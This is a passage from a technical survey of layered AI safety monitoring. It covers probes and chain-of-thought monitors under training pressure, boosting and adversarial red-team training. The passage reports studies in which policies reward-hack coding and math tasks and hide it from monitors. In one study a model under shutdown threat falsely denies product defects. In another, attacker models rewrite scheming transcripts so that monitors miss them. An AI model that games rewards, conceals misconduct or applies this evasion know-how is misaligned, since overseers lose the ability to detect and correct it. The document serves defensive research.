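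*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, to retract or correct false statements in its own answers. As in the Aether study, the probes that supplied the reward read a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers later used those probes to choose among 32 attempted corrections, and the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Training apparently did not disturb how the probes ranked the corrections, although this comparison used only one run.

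A separate pair of probes, which never affected the reward, was used to detect the false statements. They still worked on the trained model, where 85% of the statements they flagged were false and they caught 56% of all false statements. Without the same measurement on the original model, we can't tell how much accuracy the probes lost, only that they remained usable. Prasad and colleagues used the same Gemini-based procedure to label the probes' training data and evaluate the results, so any systematic errors in that procedure would affect both.

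*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested stronger pressure by training the model directly to lower the probes' scores. When the probes stayed fixed, their penalty fell to zero, but the model still helped with harmful requests. When the researchers kept refitting the probes as the model changed, harmful help fell substantially. In a separate model, honesty under pressure also improved, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a standard test.

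New probes fitted after this training detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98–0.99 after training and 0.99 before. The activations therefore still contained information about both properties. But these probes were fitted to the trained models, whereas a held-out probe has to keep working without an update. The main test also used a fixed set of labeled examples instead of any harmful answers the trained models still gave, which might be harder to detect.

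The experiments also differed from Aether's in their incentives. Hard-coding earned the Aether policy a full task reward, so the monitor penalized behavior that the rest of the reward encouraged. Among the other experiments, only Wehner and Fritz's second method had a similar conflict, because it trained the model on toxic comments while penalizing the probe's score. Toxic replies still rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. When a model gives up little by changing its behavior, honest improvement may be easier to learn than evasion, as Prasad and colleagues believe happened in their case. Their result may therefore be a poor guide to training in which misconduct is the easiest way to succeed.

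### What the trained monitor's own score reveals

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether a lab without a working held-out monitor can judge its policy by the score of the monitor in the reward. They used Llama-3.1-8B in an adapted version of the Aether study's programming environment. Two of their monitors measured how early in its reasoning the policy settled on its final answer, since a policy that hard-codes a result can settle almost immediately. One of these checked five points in the reasoning and the other checked one. A third monitor was a probe.

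The researchers used hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether code that passed the visible test worked in general. They ran each monitor three times, changing only the random seed.

| Monitor in the reward | Its typical score after training | Answers that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| Five points in the reasoning | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| One point in the reasoning | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |
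| Probe | About 0 | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| None | | 98% |

For the first two monitors, the median score was zero in every run, whether the policy cheated on a tenth of its answers or on nearly all of them. The average was no more informative, and with the one-point monitor it was lowest in the run with the most cheating. The experiment was small, and it used only a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, a setting in which reward hacking is common. But two runs with the same score and very different behavior are enough to show that the score can't distinguish them.

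The probe's low score had a different cause. Before training, the probe had separated hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the end of the policy's code. During training it read a later point, after an added question and reply about honesty, and its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. It therefore imposed hardly any penalty, and the policy behaved much as it did without a monitor. The probe had never worked at that later point, but a developer who saw only its score might have concluded that it had made the policy honest or that the policy had learned to evade it. Zhou and Tao could tell otherwise because they had recorded the score from the start and run the hidden tests.

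## Experiments on whether reasoning stays informative under training

All six monitors in the Aether study depended on text the policy wrote, and some read its chain of thought. When several layers read the same reasoning, a change in that reasoning can weaken them all at once. Reasoning is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can use it to predict a model's behavior. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitorability may be fragile under different training procedures. Training can weaken it even when no monitor affects the reward, so some of the damage seen after training against monitors may have other causes.

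### How much a monitor can learn from reasoning

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring with four variables. X is the prompt, Z is the policy's reasoning, O is its output, and Y is the attribute the monitor looks for, such as whether a piece of code is a hack. The policy writes Z after reading X, and O after reading both. Y depends only on the prompt and the output. A chain-of-thought monitor has to predict Y from X and Z.

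Let δ be the difference in accuracy between the best possible CoT monitor and the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is the average amount by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. The proof compares the probabilities of each value of Y with and without the reasoning. The best monitor picks the most likely value, so the reasoning can't raise its accuracy by more than the total change in these probabilities. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that change in terms of the mutual information.

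For example, suppose half of a policy's answers to a prompt are hacks. The probability of a hack is 60% after half of its reasoning texts and 40% after the rest. The best guess from the prompt alone is right 50% of the time and the best CoT monitor 60%, so δ is 0.1. The mutual information is 0.02 nats (units based on natural logarithms), which gives a bound of 0.2. High accuracy requires far more information. When hacks and honest answers are equally likely, the reasoning must remove at least 12% of the uncertainty for a monitor to reach 70% accuracy, 53% for 90% accuracy and 92% for 99%.

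The bound also applies to groups of monitors. If ten monitors read only the prompt and the reasoning, and some rule combines their verdicts, the group is a single CoT monitor. If training removes all information about Y from the reasoning, the ten together can do no better than the best guess from the prompt alone. The bound does not apply to a monitor that also reads the output.

Reasoning can be informative about the output and still be useless to a monitor, because

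I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The last term covers details of the output that have nothing to do with Y. For instance, the reasoning might reveal what a program's variables will be called but not whether the program is a hack.

Two kinds of error keep real monitors below the best possible accuracy. The information gap measures how far the monitor's prediction of the policy's output, based on the policy's reasoning, differs from what the policy tends to output. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the output even if it were given that output, perhaps because its instructions define hacking vaguely. If the two add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the best possible. Two monitors can differ in both errors, so one may correct the other's mistakes, but neither can recover information that the reasoning doesn't contain.

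An activation probe might recover information that the reasoning text leaves out. Anwar and colleagues show that access to the activations A, in addition to the reasoning, can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; A | X, Z)). A probe is therefore most useful when the activations contain information about Y that the text lacks. If training removes this information only from the text, a probe could still catch hacks that every CoT monitor misses, but if training also removes it from the activations, both layers fail together.

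### Less accurate monitors without a penalty

Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with a loophole. In MBPP, the programming task, the reward depended on two visible tests, while a hidden third test helped show whether the code worked in general. In BigMath, the model solved hard math problems, and the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In Lean4, the model translated mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean and earned its reward if the translation compiled, even if it was unfaithful. The monitor, another Qwen model of the same size, read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output.

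The table shows the average results at the end of training. An incorrect verdict is either a missed hack or a false alarm, and there can't be more false alarms than answers that aren't hacks. The first two percentages therefore give a range for the third.

| Task | Reward | Answers that were hacks | Monitor accuracy | Answers that were undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 3–8% |
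| MBPP | Task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 44–72% |
| BigMath | Task only | 99.1% | 31.9% | 67–68% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 90–94% |
| Lean4 | Task only | 85.1% | 16.0% | 69–84% |
| Lean4 | Task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 98% |

On all three tasks, the monitor was less accurate when its verdict was part of the reward. On MBPP, the penalty reduced hacking by about a quarter, but undetected hacks became at least five times as common. This is the mixture of removal and replacement described in the section on probability models.

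On BigMath and Lean4, the monitor's accuracy also fell sharply in the task-only runs, where it had no influence on the reward. At least 67% of the BigMath answers in these runs ended up as undetected hacks, compared with at least 90% in the runs with a penalty. Without the task-only runs, the researchers might have attributed the whole drop to the penalty. Another explanation is that ordinary training can make a policy's reasoning less informative about its behavior whenever a loophole rewards misbehavior.

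However, accuracy is a poor measure of this separation because it also depends on how common hacks are. A monitor that never flags anything would be right on 15% of the Lean4 answers after task-only training, close to the real monitor's 16%. In a repeat of the Lean4 experiment with Gemma-4-12B, another small model, accuracy fell from 73% to 17% while hacking rose from 6% to 83%. The monitor could have missed most hacks from the start and lost accuracy only because hacks became common. The Qwen policy's reasoning was also about as informative about its output after task-only training as after training that rewarded only faithful translations.

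The evidence from BigMath is stronger. When the monitor's verdict was part of the reward, the reasoning became less informative about the output than it was after training that rewarded only correct answers. The monitor also caught fewer hacks, at most 7% compared with about 32%.

On MBPP, by contrast, the monitor stayed accurate under task-only training, even though the reasoning left out most of what a reader would need to follow it. This may be because the monitor's instructions treated the lack of a detailed general plan as a sign of hacking. Nearly every answer was a hack, so even a monitor that flagged everything would have been 96% accurate.

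Adding a monitor to the reward did not always lead to evasion. When the BigMath monitor was a Llama model with more specific instructions, the trained model stayed mostly honest in two of three runs. In the third, nearly all of its answers became hacks and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply.

### Other training that changes the reasoning

Some developers train against a monitor that sees only outputs, hoping to keep the reasoning informative for a second monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons this may fail. A policy that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. Both mechanisms are forms of feedback spillover from one layer to another, and the paper introduces a countermeasure for each.

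Training for shorter reasoning can have a similar effect without involving a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, for correct answers and penalized it for long responses. A language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. Over 200 training steps, the average rating on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

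Training on documents can also change what a model reveals in its reasoning. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment that trained the same model on synthetic texts about concealing product defects, a monitor that reads reasoning, and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detects concealment. The texts contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and training did not penalize the reasoning. Before this training, the model denied a defect in under 1% of test conversations about faulty products. Afterward, it did so in 56%, and the monitor detected only 40% of those denials.

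*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training can also make reasoning more monitorable, when it uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The gains were negligible on excessively hard tasks, and allowing longer texts during training could reduce them even when performance improved. BigMath had a loophole, and its problems were very hard because the researchers kept only those that a small Llama model solved at most a tenth of the time. Its results may therefore exaggerate the damage from ordinary training.

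### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

If less informative reasoning weakens every monitor that reads it, a developer could reward informative reasoning directly. Anwar and colleagues do this by estimating I(O; Z | X), which requires neither a monitor nor labels for hacks:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to the same prompt, each with its own reasoning.
2. For each answer, the developer calculates how probable the policy considers that output after the reasoning that came with it.
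3. The developer then calculates the probability of the same output after each of the 16 reasoning texts, and takes the average.
4. The estimate for answer *i* is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the average:

   Î*ᵢ* = log π(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log [(1/16) Σ*ₖ* π(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*)].

5. The developer divides this by the length of the output, scales it, applies an upper limit, and adds the result to the reward.

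Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 texts. The average over all 16 texts is about 0.097, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1. If the reasoning is so generic that the output has a probability of 0.8 after each of the 16 texts, the estimate is zero.

The next table gives results when the reward combined the task, the monitor and this estimate. The last column comes from separate training that rewarded only genuine success.

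| Task | Answers that were hacks | Monitor accuracy | Genuine successes | Genuine successes when training rewarded only these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 11.9% | 88.9% | 71.2% | 78.3% |
| BigMath | 1.3% | 94.3% | 19.0% | 23.6% |
| Lean4 | 25.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% | 34.1% |

Undetected hacks can't outnumber total hacks, so they were also much rarer than with the task and monitor rewards alone. The accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether the monitor got better at catching the remaining hacks, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right on 88% of the MBPP answers, 99% of the BigMath answers and 74% of the Lean4 answers. Most of the clear benefit came from the policy behaving more honestly.

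A policy might also raise its reward by copying the output into its reasoning. The complete output appeared in 53% of the Lean4 reasoning texts, compared with none after training that rewarded only genuine success. Removing copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points on each of the three tasks, so copying does not explain the results.

A more serious limitation is that the policy supplies the probabilities, so the estimate measures whether the reasoning is informative to the policy. That doesn't guarantee that anyone else can understand it. To test this, the researchers rewarded a small model for solving equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. In one of five runs that also rewarded mutual information, the estimate was higher than in any other run, yet the monitor judged most of the reasoning unlikely to lead to the right answer. The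 strategy failed because the policy's accuracy at arithmetic also collapsed, but a more capable model might be able to use it and stay accurate.

### Repairing reasoning after a policy has evaded its monitor

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests whether the same reward can restore information that earlier training removed. This repair stage uses no task or monitor reward. It adds a limit on the reward for reasoning that is already informative, so training concentrates on the rest. It also adds a penalty for changing which outputs tend to follow a given piece of reasoning, so the policy can't easily give old phrases new meanings.

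The researchers trained three policies on MBPP with a monitor in the reward and chose the one that hacked most often. They then repaired it in five separate runs. As a control, they rewarded the same policy simply for writing longer reasoning. This control matters because longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, as *Monitoring Monitorability* reports. The repaired policies and the control wrote reasoning of nearly the same average length.

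| Policy | Answers that were hacks | Answers that passed every test | Hacks detected | False alarms on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After repair | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Repair without the penalty on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Unlike overall accuracy, these detection rates do not depend directly on how common hacks are. Undetected hacks fell from 85% of all answers before repair to 17% afterwards. The figure would have been 26% if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks, so most of the reduction came from less hacking, though better detection also contributed. The repaired policies were still far from transparent, since the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of their hacks.

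Detection could have seemed to improve only because the policies had stopped producing the hacks that are hardest to catch. To check this, the researchers looked only at prompts on which both the original and the repaired policy had hacked. The monitor still caught 38% of the repaired policy's hacks, and it caught 42% of hacks of the original policy's usual kind. In the Eckhardt–Lee model's terms, the difficulty θ of comparable cases had fallen.

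Another experiment swapped reasoning between the original and repaired policies. The original policy passed every test on 12% of problems when it continued from its own reasoning and on 48% when it continued from a repaired policy's reasoning. The repaired policies passed every test on 11% when they continued from the original policy's reasoning. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new reasoning, not from a change in how the policy turned reasoning into code.

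Repair also helped the model that had learned from documents to conceal product defects. False denials fell from 56% to 25% of conversations about faulty products, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%. In the model trained for short reasoning, repair restored 56% of the lost rating on the hard science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. A reward for length did about as well in that experiment, so the advantage of mutual information is less clear.

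### Monitors and probes that improve together

The repair study also tested two kinds of defense layer on the same model. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of harmful requests and cut off its reasoning at various points. Two language-model monitors predicted from the question and the partial reasoning whether the answer would be safe. A probe made the same prediction from the activations at the last word.

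The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe answers. A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, however rare unsafe answers are. The CoT monitor shown is the stronger of the two. The last column shows repair without the penalty on changed outputs.

| Requests | Layer | Before training | After repair | Repair without the penalty |
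|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | CoT monitor | 63.8% | 74.6% | 81.3% |
| HarmBench | Probe | 71.4% | 80.2% | 60.0% |
| StrongREJECT | CoT monitor | 68.1% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| StrongREJECT | Probe | 74.1% | 77.1% | 63.3% |
| SORRY-Bench | CoT monitor | 64.5% | 69.8% | 75.6% |
| SORRY-Bench | Probe | 68.5% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

With the penalty, both layers improved on all three sets, and the weaker CoT monitor improved by 3 to 10 points. The reasoning became slightly shorter, so extra length can't explain the gains. The monitors may have improved partly because the model less often planned to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer. Those plans had misled anyone who read only the reasoning.

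A single change in training can therefore move two layers in the same direction, even though one reads text and the other reads activations. This link can also be harmful, since training against a probe weakened the language-model monitors in the Aether experiments. But the layers don't always move together. Without the penalty, the CoT monitor improved on all three sets, while the probe became less accurate on two of them. Under 4% of answers on those two sets were still unsafe, so differences in the few remaining cases may account for part of the probe's decline.

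The combined defense may not improve even if each layer becomes more accurate, because both may miss the same cases more often than before. The main results of the repair study give each layer's accuracy but not how often both miss the same case, so they can't rule this out.

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and tasks with deliberate loopholes. The BigMath instructions hinted that negative answers would earn more, and the researchers first trained the MBPP policies on examples of hacks. These choices made misbehavior common enough to study, but the experiments don't show how often ordinary training would cause the same losses. The repair results on MBPP also came from a single starting policy. The method would be harder to apply to agents that act over many steps, because estimating mutual information requires the developer to sample and score alternative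 continuations. The experiments also don't establish whether repaired reasoning stays informative through further training, or when a policy tries to evade a monitor. Frontier models are already generally monitorable, though not perfectly, so a developer would mostly be trying to preserve this property rather than restore it after severe damage.

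## Experiments that train defenders on attacks and on each other's misses

In most of the experiments so far, the policy changed while the monitors stayed fixed. Developers also train the safeguards, using cases that got past them or past another layer. How much this reduces the overlap between the layers' failures depends largely on which layer's misses are used for training. In boosting, a method from the 1990s, each new classifier learns mainly from the mistakes of earlier ones so that it makes different ones.

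### Boosting

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, gives every labeled training case a weight. A classifier's error ε is the total weight of the cases it gets wrong. Before training the next classifier, AdaBoost changes the weights by a rule given in Princeton's *The training error theorem for boosting*. It multiplies the weight of each wrong case by e^α and that of each right case by e^−α, where

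α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε),

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are ten cases, each with a weight of 0.1, and classifier 1 gets two of them wrong. Then ε is 0.2 and e^α is 2. The two wrong cases rise to 0.2 each and the eight right ones fall to 0.05 each, so both groups total 0.4. After rescaling, each group has half the total weight.

The same happens for any ε. The cases classifier 1 gets wrong end up with a total weight of ε√((1 − ε)/ε) and those it gets right with (1 − ε)√(ε/(1 − ε)), and both expressions equal √(ε(1 − ε)). On the new weights, classifier 1 is therefore right exactly half the time. The next classifier has to be right more than half the time on these weights, so it must carry information that classifier 1 lacks, as Chan (2021) points out in *Notes 15*.

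Suppose classifier 2 gets both of classifier 1's misses right but three other cases wrong. That is one more mistake than classifier 1 made, but its weighted error is only 0.19. After another reweighting, classifier 3 errs on two of the five cases that both others got right, for a weighted error of 0.08. AdaBoost then combines the three classifiers in a vote, weighted by their α values of 0.69, 0.73 and 1.24, so any two outvote the third. Since no two classifiers miss the same case, the vote gets all ten right. According to Winston and Ortiz's *Boosting notes*, training stops once the vote makes no mistakes, or earlier if no available classifier has a weighted error below one half.

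Boosting rules out a copy of the previous classifier, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Let *a* be the share of classifier 1's mistakes that classifier 2 repeats, and *b* the share of the other cases that classifier 2 gets wrong. Independence requires *a* = *b*, but boosting requires only that classifier 2's weighted error, (*a* + *b*)/2, be below one half. A classifier with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1 meets that requirement even though it repeats 80% of the earlier mistakes. A lower weighted error limits the overlap more tightly, so if it is 0.1, classifier 2 can repeat at most 20% of classifier 1's mistakes.

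All of this applies only to the labeled training cases. Harmful acts that nobody has found have no weight. Wrong labels do damage because a classifier that judges a mislabeled case correctly appears to have made a mistake, so the weight of that case grows.

### Negative correlation learning

Negative correlation learning trains all the members of an ensemble at the same time and rewards them for differing from each other. It began as a method for networks that predict a number. As *A hybrid ensemble method with negative correlation learning for regression* (2021) describes it, each network's squared error gets an added penalty term, whose strength is λ. If *M* networks make predictions *f*₁ to *f*_M with mean F, and the true value is *y*, the loss for the whole ensemble is

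L = (1/*M*) Σ(*fₘ* − *y*)² − λ(1/*M*) Σ(*fₘ* − F)².

The first term measures how far the networks' predictions are from the true value, and the second measures how far they are from their own mean. Suppose the true value is 10. Two networks that both predict 12 have an average squared error of 4, and so do two networks that predict 8 and 12. The loss is 4 for both pairs when λ = 0, but when λ = 1 it is 4 for the first pair and 0 for the second, whose errors cancel.

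At λ = 1 the loss equals (F − *y*)², the squared error of the ensemble's mean, so the networks learn as if they were parts of one large network. Above 1, the loss could fall without limit as their predictions moved apart. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) therefore restricts λ to values from 0 to 1 and treats it as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

The penalty is better suited to monitors whose scores a developer averages than to monitors that each flag or pass a case. *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes these penalties as unsuitable for ensembles of classifiers and presents an alternative, AdaBoost.NC, which includes the correlation between errors in the weights that boosting gives to cases. The diversity losses for image classifiers had a similar aim, but ADP collapsed under stronger attacks, which is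 a reason not to rely on disagreement over ordinary data. If any layer can stop an action, a developer would also want to reward disagreement only on harmful cases.

### The attack loop

Both methods use a fixed set of cases. In adversarial training, an attacker keeps supplying new ones. The defender trains on the attacks it missed, and the attacker then searches for attacks that the updated defender misses. The training usually includes harmless cases too, so that the defender doesn't learn to block everything.

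When people attack a system to train its defenders, they call the attackers the red team and the defenders the blue team. When both sides are models that learn, researchers call the process co-training, or self-play if one model takes both roles.

Boosting keeps the old classifier and trains an additional one on its misses, whereas the attack loop normally updates a single defender on its own misses. This can make that defender much better without reducing the overlap between its misses and those of the other layers.

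### Language models that train against their own attackers

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, and the attacker gains the points the defender loses.

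The success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak test set fell from 86% to 49% against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and from 68% to 21% against Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also tested three automated attack methods that were not used in training. The table gives their success rates before and after training.

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
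| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every figure improved, so the models had learned more than how to resist their own attacks. But X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded against all three models most of the time.

Training against an adapting attacker helped on some tests but not on others. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 51% of the time against the 14B model trained on a fixed set of attacks, and 37% of the time against the version trained through self-play. Both versions had the same extra training to preserve their conversational ability. On DAN, a set of well-known prompts for getting around safety training, the attack success rates were about equal, at 10% and 11%.

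In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender as separate models, switching between them every ten steps. The attacker had some training before the defender started, because otherwise the defender could beat weak attacks easily and learn little. They call this method AdvGRPO and compared it with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, another method that trains two models. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B in every row. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

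| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame produced the safest defender, but that defender also refused the most harmless requests, so part of its lead may come from general caution. The Self-RedTeam row comes from the AdvGame paper. Liu and colleagues report a much better 96% on XSTest for their own 7B model, which suggests the version or the test setup differed. Within AdvGRPO, the larger attacker produced the safer defender on all three attack sets.

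In both studies, a judge's verdict was part of the defender's reward, so the defenders were also trained against a monitor and might have learned to satisfy it instead of becoming safer. Liu and colleagues give good evidence against this. They trained one 7B model with WildGuard as the judge and another with Qwen3Guard, then used WildGuard to score both models' answers to WildJailbreak attacks. Attacks succeeded 49% of the time against the model trained with WildGuard and 44% of the time against the one trained with Qwen3Guard. If training had mainly taught the models to exploit their judge's errors, the model trained with WildGuard should have had the lower rate.

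That comparison measures how many harmful answers the model gives, not whether other layers would catch them. Almost half of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked on Self-RedTeam's 7B defender. A developer who put an output filter behind it would need to know the filter's miss rate on those answers, before and after training. The main results of both studies measure the defender alone.

### Monitors that train on concealed misconduct

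A similar loop can improve monitors of AI agents. In *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute worked as a red team of attackers and a blue team of defenders. The blue team rebuilt its monitor each round after studying logs of the previous round's sabotage attempts, while keeping the false alarm rate at 1%. Its first monitor missed up to 67% of attacks. By the third round, the best monitor missed at most 6%, although the red team had also improved and could test its attacks against the monitor.

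These monitors reviewed actions after they had taken effect, and this timing mattered even more than the training. In simulated deployments, the weak first-round monitor gave more protection when it reviewed actions beforehand than the best third-round monitor did when it reviewed them afterwards.

Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*, automated both the attack and the defense. Their monitor reads the record of an agent's work and scores it from 0 to 10 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the agent's users didn't intend. They trained an attacker model to rewrite records the monitor had flagged, so that the scheming remained but was harder to see. They then trained the monitor on the rewritten records it had missed.

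To test the result, the researchers asked six language models to rewrite records that both the original and the trained monitor had flagged. The trained monitor was substantially harder to deceive, and training against one attacker also made it more robust in new domains. It became modestly better at detecting scheming, including on unfamiliar data. None of the six models had been used as an attacker in training, so the monitor can't simply have memorized one model's habits. However, one of them, Qwen3-235B, was closer to the training than the others because the researchers had built their attacker from it.

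Both monitors could already catch the unedited starting records, so the success rates measure how well detection survives rewriting. A monitor could score very well and still miss scheming that it would have overlooked without any rewriting.

Results like these depend on the attacks as well as the monitor. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate varied widely with the method used to generate attacks, and that attacks developed against other monitors also got past it.

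### Two layers and one set of attacks

Good attack data takes a lot of work to produce, so a lab is likely to use it for several layers. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) proposes running many different attackers in parallel and training monitors on everything they find. Layers trained on the same data share its gaps, which makes the data a coupling factor.

Suppose attacks come in many equally common families, and each red team finds any given family with probability 0.7, independently of other teams. A monitor misses 5% of attacks from families in its training data and 80% of attacks from other families. Within a family, two monitors' misses are independent. The table compares three ways to train the monitors.

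| Training data | Each monitor misses | Both miss | Conditional miss rate | Families in neither monitor's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use team A's attacks | 27.5% | 19.4% | 70% | 30% |
| One uses team A's, the other team B's | 27.5% | 7.6% | 27.5% | 9% |
| Both use the attacks of both teams | 11.8% | 6.0% | 51% | 9% |

Using a single team's attacks for both monitors is the worst choice, although each monitor alone performs exactly as well as in the second row. The third row, which corresponds to Apollo's proposal, has the lowest joint miss rate even though the monitors overlap more than in the second. Popov and Littlewood reached the same conclusion about running every test on both programs. The correlation between monitors is therefore not enough to choose between these arrangements.

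The advantage of the last two rows comes from the second red team, and it disappears if both teams find the same attack families. This may happen if the teams use the same model, instructions or list of known attacks. Apollo's current data pipeline, for example, inserts failures from a library of more than 40 descriptions into records of real agents' work. Monitors trained on this data could all be weak on a kind of failure that the library lacks. An attacker who can keep trying will move toward the families that neither team found. On those, both monitors miss 64% of attacks in every row of the table.

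Monitors can also share failures because they were trained on the same labels. Where no program can check whether misconduct occurred, Apollo uses other monitors to label the data and gives them information that the deployed monitor won't have, such as the strategy behind the attack. This should make the labels much more accurate, but every monitor trained on those labels is exposed to the same remaining errors.

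Keeping some attacks out of training also has a practical benefit. If a lab trains every layer on its whole collection, it has no unfamiliar attacks left for finding what the layers still miss.

### Loops that narrow or go in circles

An attacker that learns may settle on a few kinds of attack that work. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort attacks by tactic from a list of 35. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play, where the defender also adapted, no tactic exceeded 30%. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 under self-play, so an adapting defender kept the attacks more varied, though they were still concentrated on a small part of the list.

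But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker's attacks became less varied even though the defender was adapting. They tried two techniques for preserving variety, and neither solved the problem. They suggest that the loss of variety may be why their defender did worse on DAN. The two studies differ in algorithm, training data and model setup, so they don't establish which of these differences keeps attacks varied.

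Narrowing makes the remaining failures uneven, which breaks the product rule in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Suppose two layers from the same method each miss 30% of every family of attacks, and 9% of attacks in each family get past both. The loop then reduces each layer's miss rate to 2% on half of the families and leaves the rest unchanged. Each layer now misses 16% overall. The product rule predicts a joint miss rate of 2.6%, but the true rate is 4.5%, and it returns to 9% if attackers switch to the neglected families.

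A training loop can also cycle through the same attacks. For example, a monitor might be able to retain only two of three kinds of attack. The attacker uses the third, the monitor learns it and forgets the first, and the attacker goes back to the first. Each round of training defeats the current attack completely, yet one of the three always works. Boosting doesn't have this problem because it keeps the old classifiers. A developer can get a similar effect by continuing to train on old attacks, and can check for cycles by testing the newest defender against every earlier attacker. In AdvGRPO, the rewards of both sides fluctuated and then settled after about 500 steps. That alone doesn't rule out forgetting, since an attacker that has come to use a narrower range of attacks may no longer try its old ones.

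Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, every response would be safe. Their proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, meaning one with a negative score, the attacker could use that prompt every time and keep the defender's score below zero. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the state would not be an equilibrium.

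"Safe" here means that the reward model gives the response a score of at least zero. The researchers acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, but this definition is the greater limitation for a layered defense, because even a perfect equilibrium allows harmful responses that the reward model wrongly scores at zero or above. If the lab also deploys that model as an output filter, or deploys another filter with the same blind spots, the filter will miss those responses too.

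### The layer that did not train

Suppose layers 1 and 2 each miss 200 of 1,000 attacks, and 80 attacks get past both. The lab then trains layer 1 until it misses only 80 and leaves layer 2 unchanged. How many attacks now get past both layers depends on which 120 misses the training removed.

| Misses that training removes | Layer 1 misses | Both miss | Layer 2's conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
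| Only attacks that layer 2 already caught | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| A random selection | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Shared misses first | 80 | 0 | 0% |

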